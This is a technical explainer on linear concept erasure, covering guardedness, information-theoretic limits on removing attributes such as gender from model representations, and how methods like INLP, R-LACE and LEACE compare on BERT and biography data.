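# Guarantees against limited classes of adversary: linear concept erasure and what it protects

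## What is a guarantee against a limited class of adversaries?

A guarantee against a limited class of adversaries is a mathematical proof that no attacker restricted to certain tools can succeed at a certain task. An attacker with better tools may still succeed. Cryptographers have long used such guarantees. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) notes that an opponent with unlimited computing power could break almost any practical cipher, so cryptographers prove their schemes secure against opponents with limited computing power. For AI models, the best-studied guarantee of this kind comes from linear concept erasure, which edits the numbers inside a model so that no linear classifier can read a chosen property from them.

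### Gender in a short biography

At each layer, a language model turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation, written X here. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits representations of between 768 and 5,376 numbers. A concept, written Z, is any labelled property of the input, such as its topic or the gender of the person it describes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation. If the probe does well, the representation carries the concept in a form that this kind of probe can use.

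De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the standard test case in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from everything after the opening sentence. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find candidates, and a candidate's gender should make no difference to the result. But the simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and only 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified.

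Deleting first names, pronouns and titles from the text does not fully hide gender. De-Arteaga's team deleted them, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining words, using a sample balanced by gender and occupation. The classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still revealed gender, and so many other words correlate with it that deleting them all was not feasible.

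Concept erasure edits the representation of a text, rather than the text itself, so that a probe can no longer predict the concept, while changing little else. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), a linear probe identified gender 99.3% of the time from the biographies as represented by BERT, an older language model from Google. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time, according to the count in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). LEACE, a widely used linear method, reduced linear probes' accuracy on gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, *LEACE*, 2023).

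### The five parts of a guarantee

"A probe can no longer predict gender" is too loose to prove. A provable version has to fix five things, which for the biographies might be:

1. What the edit hides: the gender label attached to each biography.
2. Which predictors the proof covers: all linear ones, meaning those that take a weighted sum of the numbers in X and add a constant.
3. How to score their success: by log loss, say, or by the share of correct guesses.
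4. What access the adversary has: the edited representations and the true label for some of them, but neither the original text nor the means to change the model.
5. On which data the claim holds: the biographies used to compute the edit.

Readers can easily overestimate what such a guarantee covers. De-Arteaga's team inferred gender from pronouns and recorded two values, so an edit fitted to their labels hides that two-valued variable but does not guarantee that any finer distinction is hidden. A proof covers every predictor in the class, whereas an experiment covers only the probes that somebody trained. Because one family of probes can miss leakage that another detects, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports attacks with several further kinds of probe.

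The protection a guarantee can offer depends on what the attacker has access to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The attacker might be another hospital in the project that knows from its records which of its own patients had tubes. It trains a probe on its own patients' representations and applies the probe to everyone else's. It may also know the diagnoses. In the paper's data, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a tube, against about 1% of the rest, so anyone who knows the diagnosis already knows a good deal about the tube, and no edit to the representation can change that. Protecting against an attacker who can retrain the model's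 weights requires a different kind of guarantee.

The data clause limits the guarantee in two ways. First, guardedness, the property these proofs establish, is an average over a whole dataset. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) points out that gender can be hidden in a set of biographies as a whole while a probe trained only on the nurses still recovers it. Second, the proof applies exactly to the sample used to compute the edit, but only approximately to new biographies. For a strongly encoded concept, He and colleagues show that the squared difference between the group averages that remains on new data scales with the length of the representation divided by the number of examples. With a representation of 768 numbers and the 258,370 training biographies in *Bias in Bios*, that ratio is about 0.003. With 5,000 biographies it would be 0.15, which may not be negligible.

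### From mutual information to guardedness

The strictest standard for "X does not reveal Z" is zero mutual information between X and Z. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about Z for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. If it is zero, nobody can learn anything about Z from X alone. But mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract the information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

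Their alternative is to name the set of predictors V that the reader can use, and then measure how well the best of those does. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach, or approach, when they see X:

$$H_V(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\big]$$

Here f[X](Z) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the true label after seeing X. The log loss is 0 bits for a predictor that is certain and right, 1 bit for one that gives the truth a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The V-entropy H_V(Z) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see X and must make one constant guess. V-information is the difference between the two:

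$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid X)$$

Xu's team impose one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. For any guess a predictor in V can make after seeing X, V must also contain a predictor that makes the same guess regardless of X. V-information therefore cannot be negative, because a predictor can always ignore X. V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, and cannot exceed it when V is smaller but still includes all constant guesses.

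V-information can also be measured in practice, which is a large part of its appeal, since mutual information is hard to estimate for representations with hundreds of dimensions. One trains the best probe in V and subtracts its log loss on held-out data from the entropy of the labels. For classes of limited complexity, Xu's team prove that the estimate's error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

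Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used this to define guardedness. An edit h guards Z against V, up to a tolerance ε, if

$$I_V(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

In the ideal case the V-information is exactly zero, and no predictor in V does better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues widened the definition from log loss to a whole set of loss functions. Writing X now for the edited representation, it guards Z if, for every loss L in the set,

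$$\inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Z)\big] = \inf_{b} \mathbb{E}\big[L(b, Z)\big]$$

where b ranges over constant guesses. Linear guardedness is the case where V is all linear predictors and L may be any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two losses. Log loss is convex in the probe's raw score, and so is squared error. The plain count of wrong answers is not, and this turns out to matter.

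### An example with four points

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers and takes four equally likely values. The concept Z is 1 when the two numbers have the same sign and 0 otherwise.

| X | Z | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The two points with Z = 1 average to (0, 0), and so do the two points with Z = 0. A linear probe computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability. Its mean score is therefore b in both classes, whatever the weights. Log loss is convex in the score, so the probe's average loss within each class is at least the loss from always giving the score b. The probe therefore cannot do better than a constant guess. The best constant guess is one half, which has a log loss of 1 bit, so H_V(Z | X) and H_V(Z) are both 1 and the linear V-information is 0.

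A predictor that can multiply the two numbers is never wrong, because their product is 1 exactly when Z is 1. It can use all of the mutual information between X and Z, which is 1 bit, the most a two-valued label can have. Linear predictors can use none of it. Appending the product to the representation as a third number raises linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit, even though the product adds no information about Z that X didn't already contain. Computation can therefore increase V-information by making existing information usable, whereas no processing of X can increase mutual information.

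The same four points also show why the guarantee should specify the score. Consider a linear rule that answers "1" only when the two numbers add up to more than 1. It is right about (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and wrong about (−1, −1), so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. A linear classifier can therefore beat a constant guess on accuracy even though the representation is linearly guarded under every convex loss. These points are not guarded under the definition that Ravfogel and colleagues had used in *Null It Out*, which requires that no classifier in the class beat guessing the majority label. Under log loss, the same rule does worse than a constant guess because its one mistake is a confident one. If the logistic function converts x₁ + x₂ − 1 into the probability of a "1", then (−1, −1) gets a probability of about 5% for its true label. The loss on that point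 is 4.4 bits, which raises the average to 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

The two scores can also disagree in the other direction. Ravfogel and colleagues note in *Log-linear Guardedness* that a probe could always give the right label a probability barely above one half. If that probability were 51%, every guess would be correct, but log loss would fall by only about 0.03 bits. This case arises only where something caps the probe's confidence, because a linear probe with unlimited weights could scale up its scores and reduce the loss much further. A small amount of V-information can therefore still allow accurate guesses.

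Suppose next that the first number records a person's profession, 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Among nurses, Z is 1 exactly when the second number is 1, so a linear probe trained only on nurses predicts Z perfectly. Among surgeons, Z is 1 exactly when the second number is −1, so a linear probe trained only on surgeons is also perfect. Z is linearly guarded in the population as a whole, but not within either profession.

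This last problem remains when the class of predictors grows, because even a guarantee against every predictor depends on an assumption about what else the adversary knows. He and colleagues give a case with two independent coin flips, W and Z, and a release that reveals only whether they differ. The release alone has no mutual information with Z, so even an unlimited predictor learns nothing about Z from it. But someone who already knows W can use the release to work out Z.

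Nonlinear information can survive linear erasure in real representations, as it does in the four-point example. In an early result from *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only linear classifiers. But people who want to hide gender from a hiring system, or the presence of a chest tube from a hospital, seldom care which kind of classifier finds it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe the goal of erasure as protection against all adversaries. For people with that goal, the value of a linear guarantee depends on how much protection remains against adversaries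 outside the class.

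## Why not guarantee protection against every adversary?

A guarantee against every adversary requires the edited representation R to be statistically independent of the concept Z, which means that R has the same distribution for every value of Z. If 3% of the women's biographies land in some region of the representation space, 3% of the men's must land there too. This is the zero mutual information standard described earlier, which covers even predictors with unlimited computing power.

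A guarantee against every adversary would be useful because an organisation that shares representations cannot foresee which models other people will train on them (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020, *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*). Independence between R and Z would cover all those models at once. Near-independence would also help, because the lower the mutual information between R and Z, the less any downstream model's decisions can differ between groups. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) relies on this result, which comes from earlier work by Gupta and colleagues.

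Independence alone is easy to achieve. An edit could replace every representation with the same constant vector, which would contain no information about Z or anything else. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, notes that infinitely many edits satisfy the requirement, including these useless ones. The question is how much other information R can keep while being independent of Z.

### The cost for a single task

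Suppose people want to use the representation to predict a task label Y, such as whether someone is a surgeon. The chain rule of information theory splits what R reveals about Y and Z together in two equivalent ways:

$$I(R;Z) + I(R;Y \mid Z) = I(R;Y) + I(R;Z \mid Y)$$

Here I(R;Y | Z) is the information that R gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. Independence makes I(R;Z) zero, and I(R;Z | Y) cannot be negative, so

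$$I(R;Y) \le I(R;Y \mid Z) \le H(Y \mid Z)$$

The last step holds because R cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than a person who knows Z still has.

Let Y and Z each have two equally likely values, and let them agree 90% of the time. Knowing Z leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Y. Perfect erasure of Z can therefore preserve at most 0.47 bits of the 1 bit of information in Y.

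In fact even less survives. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, found the exact maximum for two-valued labels, assuming that the original representation determines both:

$$\max I(R;Y) = H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(Z), \qquad \Delta = \big|P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0) - P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1)\big|$$

In the example, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 bits. An edit with three outputs, "Y is 1", "Y is 0" and "unknown", achieves this. When Y and Z disagree, it always reveals Y. When they agree, it reveals Y one time in nine and otherwise outputs "unknown". For either value of Z, the three outputs then have probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, so R is independent of Z.

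The original representation would have allowed perfect accuracy, but someone who uses this R to guess Y is right 60% of the time. They are always right in the 20% of cases where R reveals Y, and right half the time in the rest. No other independent R allows better guesses, because any rule for guessing Y from R must output 1 equally often in both groups, while the right answer is 1 for 90% of one group and 10% of the other. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 80%, an average of 40%.

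The difference between 0.47 and 0.2 bits is the term I(R;Z | Y) in the chain rule. Someone who knows Y and sees "unknown" can conclude that Z equals Y. As with the two coin flips earlier, independence does not protect Z from an adversary who already knows a related fact.

Conversely, Zhao and colleagues prove that any representation that keeps all the information about Y must leak at least I(Y;Z) about the concept, which is 0.53 bits in the example. The conflict disappears if Y and Z are independent, but if they are identical, erasing all the information about Z also erases all the information about Y.

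The loss of task information therefore depends on how the task and the concept are related in the data. Akbari and colleagues varied this relation when they erased race from representations of social-media posts. In one version, African-American English made up 80% of the "happy" posts and 20% of the "sad" ones. Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more as the sample became more skewed. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence between representation and race. But the formula is another reason to expect a larger loss on data like these. With equally many happy and sad posts, Δ is 0.6, so at most 0.4 bits about sentiment can survive.

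### The cost for the whole representation

People who erase a concept often do not know what task the representation will serve. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, therefore asked how much information about X itself an independent R can keep. They assume that the edit sees only X and not the concept label, so I(R;Z | X) is zero. Putting X in place of Y in the chain rule gives

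$$I(R;X) = I(R;X \mid Z) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

R reaches this limit if someone who knows both R and Z can reconstruct X exactly. The information lost from X is then H(X) − H(X | Z), which equals I(X;Z) and cannot exceed H(Z). For a two-valued concept, the loss is at most 1 bit, however much information X contains.

The number of bits does not determine which information survives, even though the loss sounds much smaller here than for a single task. In the earlier four-point example, X contains 2 bits and the limit is 1 bit. Keeping only the first number reaches the limit, because that number is 1 half the time in both classes and so reveals nothing about Z. Keeping only the second works equally well, but keeping both reveals Z. An edit fitted without knowledge of the task might therefore discard the number that a later user needs.

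For cases where some leakage is tolerable, Chowdhury's team apply bounds from earlier work by Calmon and colleagues. An edit that keeps u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X | Z) bits about Z, so each bit kept beyond H(X | Z) means at least one more bit leaked. The best edit leaks at most u · I(X;Z)/H(X) bits.

They construct an edit that reaches the limit with no leakage, assuming that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs with two different concepts. Reconstruction requires the edit to be one-to-one within each concept group, and independence requires every group to have the same distribution of outputs. A deterministic edit can therefore meet both requirements only if the groups have the same number of possible representations, with the same list of probabilities. If they do, the "perfect erasure function" matches each representation in one group with an equally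 likely one in every other group and gives the matched representations the same output.

If the probabilities differ, Chowdhury's team map each group at random onto a shared distribution. This still erases the concept perfectly, but they write that the limit on retained information is then out of reach. That is true of deterministic edits, but a random edit with enough possible outputs can still reach it. Suppose that one group has two representations with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, and the other has two with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Give the edit three outputs:

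| Original | Probability within its group | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first | 1/2 | A or B, equally often |
| Group 1, second | 1/2 | C |
| Group 2, first | 1/4 | A |
| Group 2, second | 3/4 | B one time in three, otherwise C |

A, B and C have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in both groups, so the output is independent of the group. Anyone who knows the group can still work out the original from the output.

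Chowdhury's team tested their method on synthetic data, drawing 10,000 three-dimensional points for each of two groups from a finite set. The method erased the concept whether or not the groups' probabilities matched. It kept as much information as the bound allows when they matched, and less when they did not. LEACE kept a lot of information, but a nonlinear probe could still read the concept. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

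They also erased gender from GloVe word vectors, and religion from OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. The method leaked less than the alternatives and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones. But the proof of perfect erasure assumes that the distributions are known exactly, and here the team had to estimate them from samples.

The assumption of finitely many representations is reasonable for word vectors, since a vocabulary is finite. It is much less helpful for biographies, because almost every new text has a representation that was not in the sample and so is missing from the list of matched representations. Saillenfest extends the theory to continuous representations by replacing the matching with smooth, invertible maps, but points out that real groups overlap, which violates another of the theory's assumptions. Because of this overlap, even the best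 classifier sometimes mistakes one group for the other. Saillenfest's method must predict the group before choosing a map, so these mistakes prevent it from making the groups' distributions exactly equal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reaches the same limit, H(X | Z), by assuming instead that the rest of the content is independent of the concept. Its proof also concerns the whole population, and training on a finite sample may not satisfy its conditions.

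### Checking independence from a sample

Even if an edit made R and Z independent, this would be hard to confirm from data. If no two representations in a sample are identical, a complicated enough function can map each one to its label, so it will match Z perfectly in the sample even if R and Z are independent. To avoid such false alarms, Akbari and colleagues test only smooth functions, whose output changes gradually as R changes. They assume that any real dependence is smooth too, so the test can miss dependence that is not smooth.

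Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that no test can avoid this problem unless the representation is restricted in some way. Suppose that an encoder has K equally likely outputs, and that a coin toss sets the value of Z for each one. R then determines Z, and a predictor with the full list of assignments is never wrong. But an auditor with n examples has the assignments only for outputs in the sample. The probability that a new example has an output outside the sample is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With a million possible outputs and a sample the size of the *Bias in Bios* training set, 258,370, this probability is about 77%. If the inputs are continuous and the encoder gives each one its own output, the probability is 100%, and the auditor finds no dependence even though R determines Z.

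An attacker with a similar sample and no other knowledge would know just as little. The danger comes from attackers who have far more data or know something about how the representation encodes Z.

More generally, Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that, for deterministic encoders, a sample can certify protection against every classifier only if the chi-squared information between X and R is finite. They conjecture that the same is true for random encoders. Chi-squared information measures how much the distribution of R changes from one input to another, and it equals K − 1 for a deterministic encoder with K outputs. They also prove that a finite value is enough for certification, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

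Adding random Gaussian noise to the representation always makes the chi-squared information finite, but useful certificates may require a lot of noise. Suppose the auditor has 100,000 examples from each group. If the noise added to each number in the representation has a standard deviation equal to the length of the longest representation, the bound on the error is about 0.02, on a scale where 1 means that a classifier separates the groups perfectly. If the standard deviation is a third of that, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

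In their experiments, noise made audits more reliable. They trained an encoder to hide which of two spiral-shaped clouds a point came from, using a neural network as the auditor. The auditor measured a difference of 0.05 between the groups, but a new classifier trained on the same representations measured 0.79. Adding noise brought these figures to 0.08 and 0.13, but raised the error in reconstructing the original points from 0.09 to 1.19. On a set of simple images, noise closed most of the gap between the two measurements without increasing the reconstruction error.

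According to *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), certifying low mutual information also takes more data as the number of distinct outputs grows. An auditor could merge similar outputs to need less data, but the certificate would then cover only the merged outputs.

### Concepts hidden by encryption

The obstacles above are mostly proven. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues also conjecture that protecting a concept from a general nonlinear adversary without destroying other information is computationally intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Their reason is that X might contain the concept in encrypted form, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody could feasibly decode it without the key. They suspect, but do not prove, that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

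Suppose some of the numbers in X encode gender, encrypted with a secret key. They look random to anyone without the key, even someone who has the gender labels. Deleting everything that looks random would remove gender, but it might also remove useful content encrypted the same way.

The suspicion is provably right in one special case, where the edit reaches the limit H(X | Z), no representation occurs with two values of the concept, and an efficient decoder can reconstruct X from R and Z. An adversary could then extract the concept from X by applying the edit and running the decoder once with each possible value of Z. Only the true value gives back X, because every other value gives a representation from a different group. If the edit were efficient, this extraction would be too, which is impossible if the encryption is secure. The argument does not rule out edits that keep somewhat less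 information, so the general conjecture remains open.

The exception for known data is easiest to see with synthetic biographies. If a program picks a gender and then chooses matching pronouns and names, a programmer can change it to choose them independently of gender. For biographies that people wrote, there is no such program to edit.

The encryption argument also applies only to some adversaries. An attacker without the key cannot read the encrypted concept, so X already protects it from them. The argument gives reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee protection against attackers who have the key or unlimited computing power, but it does not rule out protection against every attacker with realistic computing power.

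## How does linear erasure shut out every linear probe?

There are infinitely many linear probes, so training and testing them one by one can't show that they all fail. LEACE rules them all out by giving every group the same average representation, a condition that anyone can check on a dataset. Researchers took several years to arrive at this condition, and their earlier methods help explain why it is the right one.

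### From one direction to a minimax game

Early erasers deleted a direction that people had chosen by hand. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a direction that captures gender in word vectors. They then replaced the vector v of each word that ought to be neutral with v − (v·g)g, where g is the gender direction scaled to length 1. The new vector has no component along g.

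Hand-picked directions miss much of the information that a linear classifier can use. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten directions defined by gendered word pairs, and a linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead deleted ten directions learned from labelled words, accuracy was 54.4%.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns which directions to delete by training a linear probe, deleting the direction of its weights from every representation, and repeating on what is left until new probes fail. Each deletion makes that round's probe useless, because its score becomes the same for every input. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension. The experiments used 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT's representations of biographies, where accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

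INLP can need many rounds even when deleting one direction would be enough. Consider a representation of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and two equally common groups with averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Across both groups combined, each number has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The group averages differ only in x₁, but x₂ is positively correlated with x₁ within each group, so a probe can subtract some of x₂ to cancel part of the noise in x₁. The least-squares probe has weights proportional to (2, −1).

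INLP therefore deletes the direction (2, −1), which moves the group averages to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). The averages still differ, so a new linear probe can still predict the group. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which leaves nothing of the representation. Deleting the direction (1, 0) instead would have made the averages equal in one step and kept x₂.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed deleting this direction, the difference between the two group averages, and called the method mean projection. In their tests on word vectors, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

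In the same year, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* described erasure as a game. One player picks the weights θ of a linear probe to make its loss small. The other picks a projection P, which deletes a fixed number of directions, to make the loss large:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_n \ell\big(z_n, \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

For squared error, the paper gives an exact solution, which deletes the direction of the covariance between the representation and the label. In the two-number example, this direction is again (1, 0). Classification with log loss has no such formula, and the search over allowed projections is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The paper's method, R-LACE, relaxes the problem by allowing these averages, then alternates between small improvements to θ and to P.

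R-LACE needed only one direction to hide gender in BERT's representations of the biographies, whereas INLP needed about 100:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.5% | 30.0% |

The same experiments showed that testing with a single probe can mislead. The team also retrained BERT to defeat a linear gender probe trained alongside it. By the end, that probe did little better than chance, but a new linear probe, trained afterwards on the same representations, identified gender 99.2% of the time.

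### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose and colleagues replaced the search for a good direction with a proof. Suppose Z has k classes, and let Z_j be 1 for inputs in class j and 0 for all others. *LEACE* proves that the following three statements are equivalent, provided that every class occurs and X has a finite average:

- X linearly guards Z (no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss).
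- Every class has the same average representation.
- Every number in X has zero covariance with every Z_j.

The last two are equivalent by simple arithmetic. Since Z_j is always 0 or 1, the average of X·Z_j is P(Z=j) times the average of X within class j. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_j) = P(Z{=}j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z{=}j] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

The probability is not zero, so the covariance is zero exactly when class j has the same average as the whole dataset.

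The proof that equal averages give linear guardedness extends the argument about the four points. Take any linear predictor Ax + a and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the value of the function at the average. Applying it within each class gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(AX + a, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_j P(Z{=}j)\, L\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z{=}j] + a,\; j\big)$$

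If every class has the same average μ, the right-hand side is the loss from always guessing Aμ + a. So for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

It remains to show that linear guardedness requires equal averages. For this it is enough to look at log loss. The best constant guess gives each class j its true frequency, P(Z=j). A linear predictor makes this guess when all its weights are zero and its constants have the right values. Now let the weights w_j for class j move slightly away from zero. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the score for class j is the predicted probability of class j minus Z_j, so the gradient of the average loss is

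$$\nabla_{w_j}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(Z{=}j) - Z_j)\,X\big] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_j)$$

If the constant guess is optimal, this gradient is zero for every class, so every covariance is zero and all the class averages are equal. If any covariance were nonzero, a predictor with small weights in its direction would beat the constant guess.

This last step uses only log loss, so a representation that is safe from linear probes under log loss is also safe under squared error and every other convex loss. Checking a two-valued concept in a representation of 768 numbers only requires comparing 768 pairs of averages.

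### The smallest edit

An affine edit r(x) = Px + b multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. If Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in X and the class indicators Z_j, the edit changes it to PΣ_XZ, and gives linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. The columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero because the indicators add up to 1, so with k classes at most k − 1 columns are linearly independent. A two-valued concept can therefore be erased by removing at most one dimension, and 18 parts of speech by removing at most 17.

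Mean projection meets this condition, so it had been giving a full guarantee before anyone proved it. But so do many other edits, some of them useless. LEACE is the edit with the smallest mean squared distance between the original and the edited representations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W\, (x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The formula works in three steps:

1. **Whitening.** Subtract the average and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. The resulting numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
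2. **Projecting.** Multiply by Q, which keeps only the part that lies in the directions of the covariance with Z, as measured after whitening (the columns of WΣ_XZ).
3. **Unwhitening.** Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

(If some directions do not vary at all, W has no ordinary inverse, and the formula uses a generalised one that leaves those directions alone.)

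Whitening matters because it breaks each number in X into a weighted sum of uncorrelated parts. The edit has to drop the parts that covary with Z. If the parts were correlated, the edit could compensate by reweighting the ones it keeps. Because they are uncorrelated, reweighting doesn't help, and the sum of the remaining parts is as close to the original number as an affine edit can get while removing the covariance with Z. This holds for each number separately, so LEACE is still the smallest edit if the distance gives some numbers, or combinations of them, more weight than others.

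For a two-valued concept, the formula becomes simpler. Write δ for the difference between the two group averages, Σ for the covariance matrix of X (assumed invertible) and μ for its overall average. Then

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The numerator of the fraction is proportional to the score of the best least-squares probe. LEACE therefore moves each representation parallel to the line between the group averages, by an amount proportional to that score.

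In the two-number example, δ is (2, 0), μ is zero and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂), replacing x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂. Since x₂ averages zero in both groups, both groups now average (0, 0). For example, the edit moves a person at (3, 2) to (1, 2) by removing (2, 0). The removed vector (2, 0) and the remaining vector (1, 2) are not perpendicular, but they become perpendicular after whitening.

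The average squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The other methods change more:

| Method | Edited representation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 |

Once the remaining subspace is fixed, an orthogonal projection such as mean projection moves each point to the nearest point in it, which is why *Null It Out* argued for such projections. But the guarantee only fixes which directions the edit must delete, not where the edited points go, and LEACE uses this freedom. Its advantage over orthogonal projection disappears if the numbers in X are uncorrelated and have equal variances. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves that projecting out a single concept direction is the same as LEACE for data with zero mean and an identity covariance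 matrix.

The smaller edit matters more when an existing model has to use the edited representation without retraining, as the later layers of a language model do, than when a new linear model is trained on it. In the example, mean projection and LEACE both leave exactly the information in x₂, so a new linear classifier trained on either version can make the same predictions. He and colleagues note that this holds for any two edits of this kind that delete the same direction, as long as the linear models are retrained to the optimum without regularisation. They compared LEACE with SPLINCE, an eraser that also preserves the covariance with a task label. On chest X-rays, the results for retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009.

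LEACE can also make a representation longer, as when (0, 2) becomes (1, 2) in the example. When Belrose's team erased a concept at every layer of a language model, representations sometimes grew uncontrollably. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection. The blend keeps the guarantee because it also satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0.

If the label of every input is known at the time of the edit, one can make an even smaller edit by shifting each group so that its average matches the overall average. In the example, this changes the representations by only 1 on average. But the edit then depends directly on the secret. He and colleagues tested an edit of this kind on chest X-rays, where the secret was whether the patient had a chest tube. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random patient with a tube higher than a random patient without one. An AUROC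 of 0.5 is chance. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the edit raised the AUROC of a neural-network probe by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited representations.

### Tests on BERT

*LEACE* repeats the biographies test with all three methods. INLP and R-LACE were allowed to delete between 1 and 100 directions, while LEACE deleted one. Only LEACE brought gender accuracy down to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it only has to evaluate a formula.

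Parts of speech are a harder test, because there are more classes. Belrose's team used them to repeat an earlier experiment called amnesic probing, which erases a concept from a model to see how much the model relies on it. They erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", from one layer at a time of BERT, a model that predicts hidden words in a sentence. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. Even after the INLP rounds, a linear probe could still beat the majority guess.

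The erasure method changed the experiment's conclusion. INLP worsened BERT's predictions most when applied at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is better evidence about parts of speech, because INLP deleted 360 dimensions, which is bound to remove a lot of other information too.

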